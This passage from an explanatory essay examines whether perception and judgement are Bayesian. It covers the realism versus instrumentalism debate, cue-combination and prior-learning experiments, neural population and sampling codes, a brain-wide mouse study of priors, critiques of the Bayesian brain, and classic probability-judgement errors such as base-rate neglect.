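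We start with a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the system never leaves once inside. We then interpret each agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. If a room is so well insulated that it always stays between 19°C and 25°C, a box that sits in the room and does nothing counts as a good regulator, with the permanent belief that the temperature is in that range. So the theorem gives little support to the argument in *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* that an agent needs a compact causal model to steer the world well, because the model the theorem guarantees may be as empty as the box's.

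### Block and Rescorla on pea plants

Rescorla defends realism about Bayesian models that explain a lot. He argues that the success of such a model gives us good reason to think that the mind has probabilities and updates them roughly as the model describes. Instrumentalists treat the model only as a tool for predicting what the mind will do. Most of them believe that electrons exist, and are instrumentalists only about Bayesian models of the mind.

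Colombo and Seriès take an instrumentalist view of Bayesian models of perception. They argue that the experiments behind these models are meant to predict people's performance and don't describe a mechanism. A system could also produce good estimates from noisy signals without representing any probabilities, for instance by using a look-up table that lists the right output for every input.

In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, the philosopher Ned Block (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from what we know about neurons. Cells that respond most strongly to vertical lines also respond to lines tilted by as much as 30 degrees. Some researchers interpret this activity as giving some probability to each tilt, but when we look directly at a vertical line, we see no hint of a tilt. Block allows that perception could be probabilistic without seeming so. His main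 objection is that nobody has found a mechanism by which the brain combines the responses of many cells to work out how likely each tilt is, although a neuroscientist can do this. He thinks we should treat the probabilities as a useful fiction until someone finds such a mechanism.

Block later added an argument from evolution, which Rescorla quotes from Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Evolution favours behaviour that fits Bayesian norms, however an organism produces it, so Block calls evolution "a pro-instrumentalist mechanism". His example is an experiment by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), who divided the roots of pea plants between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient level, but the level was constant in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low.

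Expected utility theory can recommend this pattern. Suppose a plant needs 4 units of food to survive. A steady supply of 3 units will kill it, but a gamble between 1 and 5 gives it an even chance of surviving. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this pea plant better at making decisions than you are?*, Kacelnik believed that nobody had demonstrated an adaptive response to risk in an organism without a nervous system before. Block argues that the plants behave as if they represented the average supply and its uncertainty, though they almost certainly don't. He argues that the same might be true of our perceptual systems.

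Dener and co-authors suggest that at least some of the effect has a simpler explanation, because plants respond non-linearly to nitrogen. Suppose a root grows by 1, 4 and 9 units at nutrient levels of 1, 2 and 3. If the level alternates between 1 and 3, average growth is 5, compared with 4 at a steady level of 2. At higher levels, growth might tail off, with 15, 18 and 19 units at levels of 7, 8 and 9. Alternating between 7 and 9 then gives an average of 17, compared with 18 at a steady 8. Such a root would grow more when nutrients varied only if they were scarce, even though nothing in the plant measured the variability.

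Rescorla agrees that the plants have no degrees of belief. They respond to objective probabilities, meaning facts about how the nutrient supply varies, just as a machine can respond to how often a coin lands heads without having beliefs about the coin. He also points out that nobody has offered a Bayesian model of root growth, with a prior and a likelihood, that makes precise predictions about a range of results. Some Bayesian models of human perception do this, including one that accounts for several illusions of motion.

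Rescorla also accepts that a system can simulate Bayesian inference without implementing it. It might use a look-up table, or learn from rewards which response to give to each input. But he sees no reason why evolution would favour simulation. In principle, the universe might also behave as if subatomic particles existed when they don't, but physicists would take this seriously only if someone turned it into a theory that explained as much as modern physics. Rescorla thinks instrumentalists should offer a similarly detailed rival to the best Bayesian models. He also argues from how people's responses change with their surroundings, relying on experiments on perception and movement.

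Asking critics for a rival explanation works well against those who propose look-up tables. A table covering every combination of six visual cues, each with ten levels, would need a million entries, and a change in the environment could make most of them wrong. It works less well against critics who suspend judgement. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend agnosticism because they doubt that Bayesian models have any special advantage. They argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, no more unifying and no more rational than the alternatives, and that it is contentious whether the evidence favours it overall. If they are right, realists can't appeal to the unusual explanatory success of Bayesian models.

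Even if a Bayesian model's success is real, and the model explains behaviour rather than just predicting it, someone can still reject the claim that the agent represents probabilities. A Bayesian model can explain an illusion by showing that the mistaken percept is the best guess, given which scenes are common and how noisy the signal is. That explanation would still hold if evolution had built those best guesses into a mechanism with no probabilities in it. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that a model of inputs and outputs can be explanatory without describing the mechanism in between. Biologists, for instance, explain why some cicadas have life cycles lasting a prime number of years by showing that these cycles overlap least with those of other species.

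### The case of *E. coli*

*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of food is rising, it tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the food. Chemical tags on its receptors record the concentration from a few seconds earlier, and the bacterium detects the rise by comparing the current concentration with that record.

A 2021 paper by Nakamura and Kobayashi, which Virgo and his co-authors cite, connects the bacterium's steering network with optimal filtering, which is Bayesian inference about something that changes over time. A close match between the two would support the behavioural claim. With a suitable interpretation map, we could also read the bacterium's chemical state as a belief about whether it is swimming towards food, as we can read the two counters as a belief about a coin.

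But only the behavioural claim is plausible here. The chemical state mainly controls how often the cell tumbles, and the cell has no apparent way to use it to answer a different question. Also, if food in a new environment usually came with a poison that the cell couldn't detect, a Bayesian that learned this would stop swimming towards the food. A single bacterium would presumably keep going, and its descendants would change only through mutation and selection.

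### Which view researchers take

The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026) includes a study of what cognitive scientists write about their Bayesian models. The researchers collected 6,941 quotations from 211 papers, and three language models scored each one for realism and instrumentalism. An expert scored about 250 quotations by hand to check the language models' scores. On average, 160 papers (75.8%) leaned towards instrumentalism, 39 (18.5%) leaned towards realism and 12 were mixed. Papers often combined the two views, and only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers.

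*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) appears to describe the same project in more detail, using a slightly different set of 6,858 quotations from 210 papers. It divides a realism scale from 0 to 100 into seven bands. Only 1.4% of papers had all their quotations in one band, while 59.5% had quotations in four or more. Papers on perception and movement scored 8.8 points higher for realism than papers on higher cognition.

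The apparent majority for instrumentalism may partly result from the scoring. In the version Kucuk and colleagues describe, sentences that only describe or apply a Bayesian model score between 11 and 27, well towards the instrumentalist end, so a scientist who says nothing about mechanisms would look like an instrumentalist. The mixture of views within papers is harder to attribute to the scoring, though the three language models agreed poorly on quotations near the middle of the scale. This mixture suggests that a scientist who calls the brain Bayesian may not have one definite claim in mind.

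### Four tests

*Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* offers one way to distinguish real degrees of belief from states that we can merely describe as such. It argues that a degree of belief must have enough of the causal powers that rationality calls for. People can have beliefs and still be biased, but a being that could draw almost none of the inferences it should would have no beliefs at all. On this view, it matters how many different things an agent can do with the same internal state. Two of the following tests look for this in behaviour, and two look inside the agent:

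1. Coherence across questions. The agent's answers to many different questions should all fit the same prior and likelihood. After 7 heads and 3 tails, a reasoner with a uniform prior gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads. It should give the next two tosses a 46% chance of both being heads, because the first head would be further evidence that the coin favours heads. Squaring 2/3 gives only 44%.
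2. Immediate transfer. When the agent learns of a new prior or cost, its behaviour should change at once in the right way, without practice. Suppose we tell the reasoner that nine in ten coins from this mint are fair and the rest land heads 80% of the time. Its forecast should drop from 67% to 55%. Failure is less informative than success, since the agent may not have understood or believed us.
3. A readable quantity. Researchers should be able to find something inside the agent that tracks the probability it ought to hold, including when its best guess stays the same and only its uncertainty changes. This is not enough alone, because a sheet of paper listing the tosses also contains the information.
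4. A working intervention. Changing that quantity should change the agent's behaviour as the corresponding change in probability would. Ideally this should hold for several kinds of behaviour, including some that the researchers didn't use to find the quantity.

The two counters pass the last two tests for their single output, the forecast. Anyone can read the counters, and turning the heads counter from 7 to 17 raises the forecast from 67% to 82%, exactly as ten more heads would. But the device can't produce anything except that forecast, and it can't use the news about the mint. The grid of 101 possible biases can pass all four tests if we add a way to enter new priors and get answers to questions about the bias.

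Passing all four would be good evidence for the representational claim. To support the process claim as well, researchers would need to find the prior and the likelihood separately inside the agent. They could then change the prior alone and check that the posterior moves by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

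## Experiments on perception and movement, and recordings from brains

Bayesian models have had their greatest success with perception and movement. In these tasks an experimenter can control how noisy a signal is and how often each stimulus appears, so the modeller has less freedom to choose a prior and a likelihood after seeing the data. The results also don't depend on whether people know anything about probability.

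### Combining sight and touch

Suppose a person looks at a block while holding it between finger and thumb. It looks 50 mm tall but feels 55 mm tall. The errors in sight and touch are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch.

If every height h was equally probable beforehand, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two likelihoods:

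exp(−(h − 50)² / (2 × 2²)) × exp(−(h − 55)² / (2 × 4²))

This product is a bell curve. Its peak is the average of the two estimates, each weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Here those values are 1/4 and 1/16, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The best estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm. The combined variance is (4 × 16)/(4 + 16) = 3.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm. Adding touch, the less precise sense, therefore makes the estimate slightly more precise than one from sight alone.

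Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this rule with a virtual ridge about 55 mm high. People judged its height by sight alone, by touch alone and with both senses. The researchers could add noise to the picture, and could make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm to measure how much weight people gave each sense. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, report that the measurements from each sense alone predicted the weights and the precision of the combined judgements. As the picture got noisier, people relied more on touch.

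Other researchers have found the same pattern for many pairs of cues, including sight with hearing and different visual cues to depth. This is good evidence for the behavioural claim, because researchers derive the prediction from the single-sense trials before they look at the combined ones. But the prediction is about a weighted average, and a system might get the weights right without representing a probability for each height. The experiment also assumes a flat prior, so it doesn't test whether people combine what they sense with what they already expect.

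### Learning a new prior

Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested this in 2004, in an experiment that Rescorla describes. People reached for a target in virtual reality without seeing their hand. Halfway through each reach, they briefly saw a marker for their finger's position, but the computer had shifted the marker sideways by a different amount each time. The shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm for some people, and a distribution with two peaks for others.

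Suppose the marker appears to be 2 cm off. If it is slightly blurred, so that its apparent position also has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, a Bayesian gives equal weight to the marker and the average shift, and corrects for a shift of 1.5 cm. If the marker is so blurred that the standard deviation is 1 cm, the Bayesian gives it a weight of only 0.2, and the best correction is for 1.2 cm.

People behaved much like this. After many reaches they corrected for a mixture of what they saw and the average shift, and they relied more on the average when the marker was more blurred. They saw where their finger ended up only on trials with a sharp marker, so they could not have learned by trial and error how much to correct for a blurred one. Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main behavioural findings. However, Rahnev and Denison note that people in the original experiment underestimated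 how uncertain the blurred feedback was, so the match was not perfect.

Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer (2011) found a similar effect in judgements of distance. People travelled along a straight path in virtual reality and then tried to travel the same distance again. In each session the distances came from a short, medium or long range, and people's reproductions shifted towards the average for that session. They received feedback on their accuracy only in a few training trials at the start. Petzschner and Glasauer explained this shift with a Bayesian model that updates its prior over distances after every trial.

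Another experiment on distance compared a Bayesian model with a rival. People who steer to a remembered spot using only their sense of their own motion often go too far. The older explanation is that the brain loses track of some of the distance as it adds up its speed over time. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018) proposed that people instead have a prior that favours slow speeds, and so underestimate how far they have gone. The two explanations predict different results when the scene contains fewer visible elements and so gives poorer information about speed. A prior should then have more influence and make people overshoot by more, whereas this loss should stay the same. Rescorla reports that people did overshoot by more. The Bayesian model also accounted for their tendency to stop short of very distant targets.

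### The argument from altered priors

Rescorla uses such experiments to argue for realism. When people's surroundings change, the way they turn sensations into judgements quickly changes too, in the direction that a new prior would produce. A realist can explain this by saying that people have a prior and it has shifted. An instrumentalist can describe the new behaviour with a new prior, but has no reason to expect that change over any other.

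Block was unconvinced, writing that whatever simulates a prior in the brain "might also be able to simulate the effect of change of priors". Rescorla replies, as he does about simulation in general, that critics need to offer a specific model. The obvious candidate, learning from rewards, can't explain Petzschner and Glasauer's result, because the participants received almost no feedback.

A simpler possible explanation is that the brain keeps a running average of recent distances and combines it with each new measurement, giving the measurement a weight of 0.7 and the average a weight of 0.3. It would then judge a 10 m path to be 9.4 m in a session where the average is 8 m, and 11.2 m in a session where the average is 14 m. This mechanism needs no feedback or probabilities. It is also hard to distinguish from a Bayesian learner by behaviour alone, because when the noise stays constant, a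 Bayesian learner tracking a slowly changing average also settles on nearly fixed weights.

The blurred markers are harder for such a mechanism to explain. Its weights would have to change with the blur, by about the right amount, on trials where people never learned the outcome. Someone could add a rule for that, but to work at every level of blur, the rule would need an internal quantity that tracks how uncertain the signal is, which is already part of the representational claim. So the argument from altered priors is stronger when an experiment varies the noise as well as the prior.

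### Transfer tests

Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian made a similar point in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (2009). They showed how a process that barely resembles Bayesian inference could combine cues almost optimally, and concluded that near-optimal performance is a weak test of whether a process is Bayesian. They proposed testing for immediate transfer instead. Suppose people learn one prior with one set of rewards, and a different prior with different rewards. If the experimenter then pairs the first prior with the second set of rewards, a Bayesian should respond correctly without further practice.

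The results have been mixed. In *How much to trust the senses* (2014), Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Kording taught people how reliable visual cues were in different colour contexts. When the prior changed, people carried over what they had learned about the cues' reliability, as a Bayesian agent would.

Reneta Kiryakova and colleagues found less transfer in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (2020). People had to find a hidden target using a cluster of dots scattered around it, and they also learned where targets tended to be. Later, the researchers introduced a more widely scattered cluster. A Bayesian would immediately trust it less than the clusters seen before, but people gave it about as much weight as the medium-width ones. In a follow-up where the researchers told people how variable the target locations were, people trusted the new cluster less, though their weights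 were still far from ideal.

Changes of goal seem to transfer more easily. In an experiment by Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012), also described by Rescorla, people reached quickly for either a small circle or a wide bar while a force sometimes pushed their hand sideways. They corrected for the push when aiming at the circle, but not when aiming at the bar, where a sideways error didn't matter. Optimal control theory predicts this, because correcting takes effort. But people may have had a lifetime of practice with wide and narrow targets, so this is a weaker test than one with an unfamiliar combination of prior and reward.

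Together, these experiments suggest that people have partly separate knowledge of what is common, how reliable their senses are, and what they want to achieve. A pure look-up table would not have this structure. But people don't always recombine the parts correctly, and explicit instructions can affect whether they do.

### Where perception falls short

Rahnev and Denison collected examples of suboptimal performance on eight kinds of perceptual task. In one of their own experiments, 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person did 480 trials on each of four days. The two answers were equally likely to be right, but in 57 of the 68 sessions people favoured one of them by more than chance would explain. Their biases were fairly stable from day to day. Because different people are biased in different directions, a group's average can look optimal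 even when most of its members are not.

People also don't always combine cues optimally. When people located something by sight and hearing, they treated sight as more reliable than it was. In other experiments, people did no better with two cues than with one. Children don't combine cues optimally until they are about ten. Rahnev and Denison add that researchers usually expect optimal results in this field, so they may underreport the exceptions.

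Many of these failures are weak evidence about whether perception is Bayesian. Rahnev and Denison counted people as suboptimal if they departed from a standard set of assumptions, one of which is that people adopt the experimenter's prior and costs. Someone asked to report faint signals might say "nothing there" too often because a false report feels like lying. That person could be an ideal Bayesian with an unusual cost function. Illusions are ambiguous too. When people lift a small object and a large one of the same weight, the small one feels heavier. Rescorla cites a Bayesian model that reproduces this illusion by estimating the objects' relative densities, even though the illusion seems to go against a prior that small things are lighter.

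The results on confidence are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian view. A Bayesian's confidence in a judgement should follow the posterior probability that it is correct. Rahnev and Denison cite studies in which simpler rules described some or most people better. These rules base confidence on how uncertain the signal is but not on the posterior. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) describe four experiments where people chose among several options, and most of the information in the sensory signal was lost before the decision. If the brain had a full posterior over the options and could use all of it, people should have done better.

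It can be hard to tell whether someone is using the wrong method or using the right one imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* argues that earlier studies of suboptimal perception could not separate these possibilities, because they did not compare models that varied the two independently. The distinction matters here because the process claim allows approximate inference but not just any rule. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, autistic and non-autistic people both took sensory uncertainty into account, and both departed further from the optimal decision rule when the contrast was low, a result that fits either explanation.

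Alan Stocker, a psychologist who builds Bayesian models of vision, replied to Rahnev and Denison in *Credo for optimality*. He argues that a brain can be optimal given its own limits, and that researchers have only begun to explore those limits. His main example is a bias in judging the tilt of lines. A simple Bayesian model predicts that people's estimates will move towards common angles, but the estimates often move away from them. Stocker and Xue-Xin Wei found that the model predicts this bias if it assumes that the brain has limited resources for representing angles and uses more of them for common ones. In a separate reply, Christopher Summerfield and Vickie Li also argue that perceptual distortions help the brain use its resources efficiently.

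A critic could object that any behaviour is optimal under some added constraint. Stocker's example partly avoids this objection because the same constraint led to a new law relating people's biases to how finely they can tell stimuli apart, which other experiments can check. Stocker shares Rahnev and Denison's goal of building detailed models that work across many tasks. He disagrees only with their proposal that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal, because he thinks assuming optimality is the best way to find such models.

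### How neurons could carry uncertainty

If brains do represent probabilities, there must be something in the activity of neurons that does it. Neuroscientists have two main proposals.

According to the theory of population codes, a group of neurons represents a whole distribution at once. Each neuron responds most strongly to a preferred value, such as a particular height. Rescorla describes a version in which the mean of the distribution is the average of the preferred values, weighted by how many times each neuron fires. The variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes, so uncertainty is lower when the neurons fire more.

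In this scheme, combining cues takes only addition. Suppose one group of neurons responds to the sight of the block with 40 spikes, centred on 50 mm, and a similar group responds to its feel with 10 spikes, centred on 55 mm. A third group that adds up the spikes will have 50, centred on (40 × 50 + 10 × 55)/50 = 51 mm. If 40 spikes correspond to a standard deviation of 2 mm, then 10 correspond to 4 mm and 50 to about 1.8 mm. Bayes' rule gives the same combined estimate and standard deviation, but here no neuron has to calculate a weight. This partly answers Block's objection that nobody had found a mechanism for combining the responses of many cells, although the brain may use a different one.

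A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) explain in *The Redemption of Noise* that this variation, which scientists often treat as a nuisance, is essential to how the brain encodes probability distributions in the population-code theory that Wei Ji Ma and colleagues published in 2006.

In a sampling code, by contrast, the activity varies because at each moment it represents one possible state of the world, drawn at random from the posterior. While the person holds the block, the activity might correspond to 50 mm, then 53, then 49, then 51. The spread of these values represents the uncertainty. Like the sampler that estimated the coin's bias, a sampling code needs many draws, and therefore time, to produce a good estimate. However, it can represent distributions of any shape, including ones with several peaks.

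Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, make the main prediction that activity should vary more when perception is more uncertain. If the brain uses simple population codes, total activity should instead fall as uncertainty rises, and a weighted sum of spike counts should give the logarithm of the odds. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, offer some support for sampling. They worked out how activity should vary if the visual cortex made inferences suited to natural images, and recordings from macaque monkeys fitted the theory. Neither proposal is well confirmed yet, and the brain might use both.

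### Recordings from monkeys and people

In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020), Edgar Walker and colleagues tested whether monkeys use the uncertainty represented in their visual cortex. Two monkeys saw a striped pattern and had to decide which of two categories it came from. Both categories were centred on the same angle, but one contained a narrow range of angles and the other a wide range. The best place to draw the line between them depends on how uncertain the monkey is about the angle, so a good guess at the angle is not enough to choose well.

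The researchers recorded from many neurons at once and used their activity to estimate the likelihood of every possible angle on each trial. These likelihoods predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate of the angle did. The result held even among trials with the same angle, so it did not just reflect differences between the pictures. Random changes in the brain's activity seem to have altered how uncertain the monkeys were, and their decisions changed accordingly.

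In *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, Chetverikov and Jehee (2023) used brain scans and found something similar in people. A moving object leaves a streak in the visual signal, which could come from motion in either of two opposite directions. If the brain uses the streak as a cue, its distribution over directions should have two peaks. The distributions the researchers decoded from the scans had two peaks and predicted the direction and size of people's errors. A mean and a variance would not be enough to describe such a distribution.

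Finding a prior, a likelihood and a posterior separately is harder. In log odds, the posterior is the sum of the prior and the evidence, so a signal that follows one of them will usually correlate with the others. *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability* describes this difficulty. The researchers could not put all three quantities into one statistical model, so they first looked for regions that followed people's own posterior probabilities, and found one on the left side towards the back of the brain. They then checked separately whether the same region carried the prior and the likelihood.

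Failing to find a probability signal in the brain can also mislead. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* reports no signal anywhere in the cortex when using a model in which activity rises or falls steadily with the probability of an event, but clear signals in the prefrontal and parietal regions when using a more flexible model.

### A prior across the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a large collaboration of neuroscientists, has carried out the most extensive search for a prior. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from 139 mice doing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drink of water. The patch appeared on one side with 80% probability for 20 to 100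 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning.

On some trials the patch had no contrast, so the mouse could rely only on its expectations. The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of these trials. The researchers also simulated an animal that calculated the best possible prior from all the previous trials and chose each side with that probability. It was right 61.1% of the time. An animal that always chose the more probable side would do better. After a switch, the mice took about twice as long as the simulated animal to adjust.

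The researchers then tried to read this ideal prior from the half-second of brain activity before the patch was due. Brain recordings and the prior both drift slowly, so they can match by chance. To guard against this, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 made-up sequences of trials for each session, and counted the real prior as present only if they could read it better than at least 95% of the made-up ones. It was present in 73 of 242 brain regions, or about 30%. When they added data from another recording method and corrected more strictly for the number of tests, the figure was 24%. These regions included the relay between the eye and the cortex, the primary visual cortex, and areas that control movement.

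The authors take this as support for a brain in which information flows in many directions, as in a large Bayesian network. It certainly counts against the idea that the prior enters only at the last stage of a decision. But the results from a different task were less uniform. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained mice to tell tones apart while one answer earned more water than the other. They could decode the sounds from activity in the auditory cortex regardless of what reward the mice expected.

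Findling and colleagues also found that the mice probably weren't calculating the ideal prior. An average of each mouse's own recent choices, with older choices counting for less, matched both its behaviour and its brain activity better. The influence of a past choice faded over about five trials.

If a mouse turns the wheel the wrong way, it can infer from the missing reward that the patch was on the other side. A Bayesian would update towards that side, but this rule updates towards the side the mouse chose. It therefore predicts that mice will perform worse after a mistake, and they did. The rule works like the device with two counters, except that it counts the animal's own choices and gradually forgets them. At the best rate of forgetting, performance is only 1.9% lower than with the Bayesian prior, so there would be little pressure to replace the rule.

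### Why decoding is not enough

The mouse study shows how researchers can decode a quantity an animal isn't calculating. The ideal prior and the average of recent choices usually rise and fall together, so a decoder trained to find one will also pick up the other. If nobody had compared the alternatives, the 73 regions would have looked like good evidence for exact Bayesian inference.

A decoder can also find information that the brain never uses. Light on the retina carries information about every object in view, but most of it has no effect on what the person does next. The signal might also come from the body, because a mouse that expects the patch on the right may lean that way. Brain activity that only registers the mouse's posture would then reveal its expectation. Findling and colleagues could predict the prior from videos of the mice's bodies in 65 of 171 sessions. When they subtracted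 the part of the prior that the videos could predict, they could still decode the remainder from brain activity.

The decoded prior also predicted which way the mice would turn when they couldn't see the patch. This makes it more likely that the signal affects their choices, but something else could cause both. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and check whether the choices shift, mostly when the patch is faint and hardly at all when it is bright. In Walker's monkeys, neurons also carried information about uncertainty that predicted the monkeys' decisions. This is close to what the representational claim requires, but nobody altered that information to test whether the decisions would change.

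### Is the Bayesian brain a myth?

In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, the biomechanics researcher Madhur Mangalam argues that the approach has become unfalsifiable. Researchers adjust the prior or say that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference when behaviour doesn't fit, and they move to a different level of description when neural recordings don't. For example, some theories predict that certain neurons in monkeys will respond less to a stimulus when it is expected to repeat. One set of recordings did not show this, and defenders suggested that the effect might occur at another scale or only in some tasks.

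Mangalam includes the experiment on sight and touch in this criticism, saying that researchers usually infer the priors and likelihoods from the behaviour they are meant to explain. This is wrong about that experiment, because Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and used the results to predict what people would do with both. Stocker had already argued that a Bayesian model can be specified before an experiment and then tested on a new task with the parameter values from an old one. Such models do sometimes fail, as when people relied on the scattered dots more than they should have, and when a simpler rule described mice better than the ideal prior did.

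The criticism applies more strongly to the slogan that the brain is Bayesian. The failure of any one model doesn't refute the slogan, so the slogan predicts very little by itself. A claim about a particular task that specifies the prior and the form of approximation is much easier to refute.

Mangalam also argues that Bayesian inference is biologically implausible. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, and representing full distributions over thousands of variables would take too much mass and energy. Neural activity also has frequent large bursts that don't follow the bell curves in most Bayesian models, and neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways. He argues that natural selection favours quick methods that work well enough.

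The point about energy is a good reason to reject exact inference over everything at once, but few researchers defend that. It counts less against population and sampling codes, which avoid listing every probability. The point about bell curves is weaker, because Bayes' rule works with distributions of any shape, and researchers often choose bell curves to make the mathematics easy. A neuron's noise also need not have the same shape as the distribution it helps to represent. The mice seem to use a quick method, but the reaching experiments suggest that people's methods are at least sensitive to uncertainty.

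Mangalam instead recommends treating cognition as emerging from the continuous interaction of brain, body and surroundings. On this view, an organism can anticipate events without an internal model, because its history and present state constrain what it does next. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed, without working out where it will land.

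This is a plausible account of some skills, and it gives a reason not to assume that accurate action requires a stored distribution. But the brain could be a dynamical system and still perform Bayesian inference, since any physical device that carries out Bayes' rule is a dynamical system. Mangalam acknowledges that it "remains an open challenge" for these approaches to make tightly constrained predictions. To compete with the Bayesian account of sight and touch, a dynamical model would have to predict, from how people use each sense alone, how they combine the two.

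## Experiments on how people judge probabilities

People come close to Bayes' rule in many perceptual tasks, but they do much worse when asked for a probability. From the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected many of the best-known errors and attributed them to heuristics, quick methods of judgement that usually work but sometimes go badly wrong.

### The taxi problem

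A taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that in similar light the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the taxi was blue?

The prior for blue is 0.15. The probability that the witness says "blue" is 0.8 if the taxi was blue and 0.2 if it was green. So the posterior is:

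(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

In one experiment, people are told that 15% of a city's taxis are blue and the rest are green, and that a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says a taxi was blue. They are then asked how likely it is that the taxi was blue. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the probability is 12 in 29, or about 41%. Most people answer about 80%, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

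Some people may misunderstand the question by taking the witness to be right on 80% of the occasions when they say "blue", which would make 80% the correct answer. But Kahneman and Tversky also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size and green taxis caused 85% of the accidents. The calculation is the same and the 80% is just as easy to misread, yet people's answers were much closer to the Bayesian one. People seem to use a base rate more readily when it looks like a cause.

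### Linda and the wheel of fortune

In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so no choice of prior and likelihood could make the second more probable.

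Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes a related result that this can't explain. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave higher estimates for "ing", even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

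In the classic experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A Bayesian might reasonably treat a number in someone's question as a hint, but these people had watched the wheel spin and so had reason to think the number was random.

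### Updating too little and too much

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards had found an error that seems to go the other way. One of his demonstrations used two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with the numbers reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets 8 reds and 4 blues. Each red multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue divides them by the same amount. The final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people say 70% to 80%, an underestimate that Edwards called conservatism.

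A single formula can describe both errors:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

For a Bayesian, a and b are both 1. An answer of 80% to the taxi problem fits a = 0 and b = 1. In Edwards's problem the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and a makes no difference. An answer of 75% to that problem fits b = 1/3, as if each chip counted for a third as much as it should. So someone could both neglect base rates and update too little on the evidence.

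The weight on the evidence also depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a single card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds. The researchers varied how lopsided the decks were, and paid people in a way that rewarded accuracy. If a fraction p of the first deck is spades and the same fraction of the second is diamonds, then after seeing a spade a Bayesian gives the first deck a probability of p. The strength of the evidence, S, is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On average people behaved as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76, which gives these answers:

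| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted formula | Weight on the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 53% | 1.6 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

Earlier researchers had mostly missed the overreaction because they hadn't used weak enough evidence. According to Augenblick and his co-authors, a 2019 survey by Daniel Benjamin covers 21 papers on problems of this type, and none of the papers that showed people a single draw used a p below 60%. In a second experiment, Augenblick's team also varied the prior and found the same pattern, along with modest base-rate neglect.

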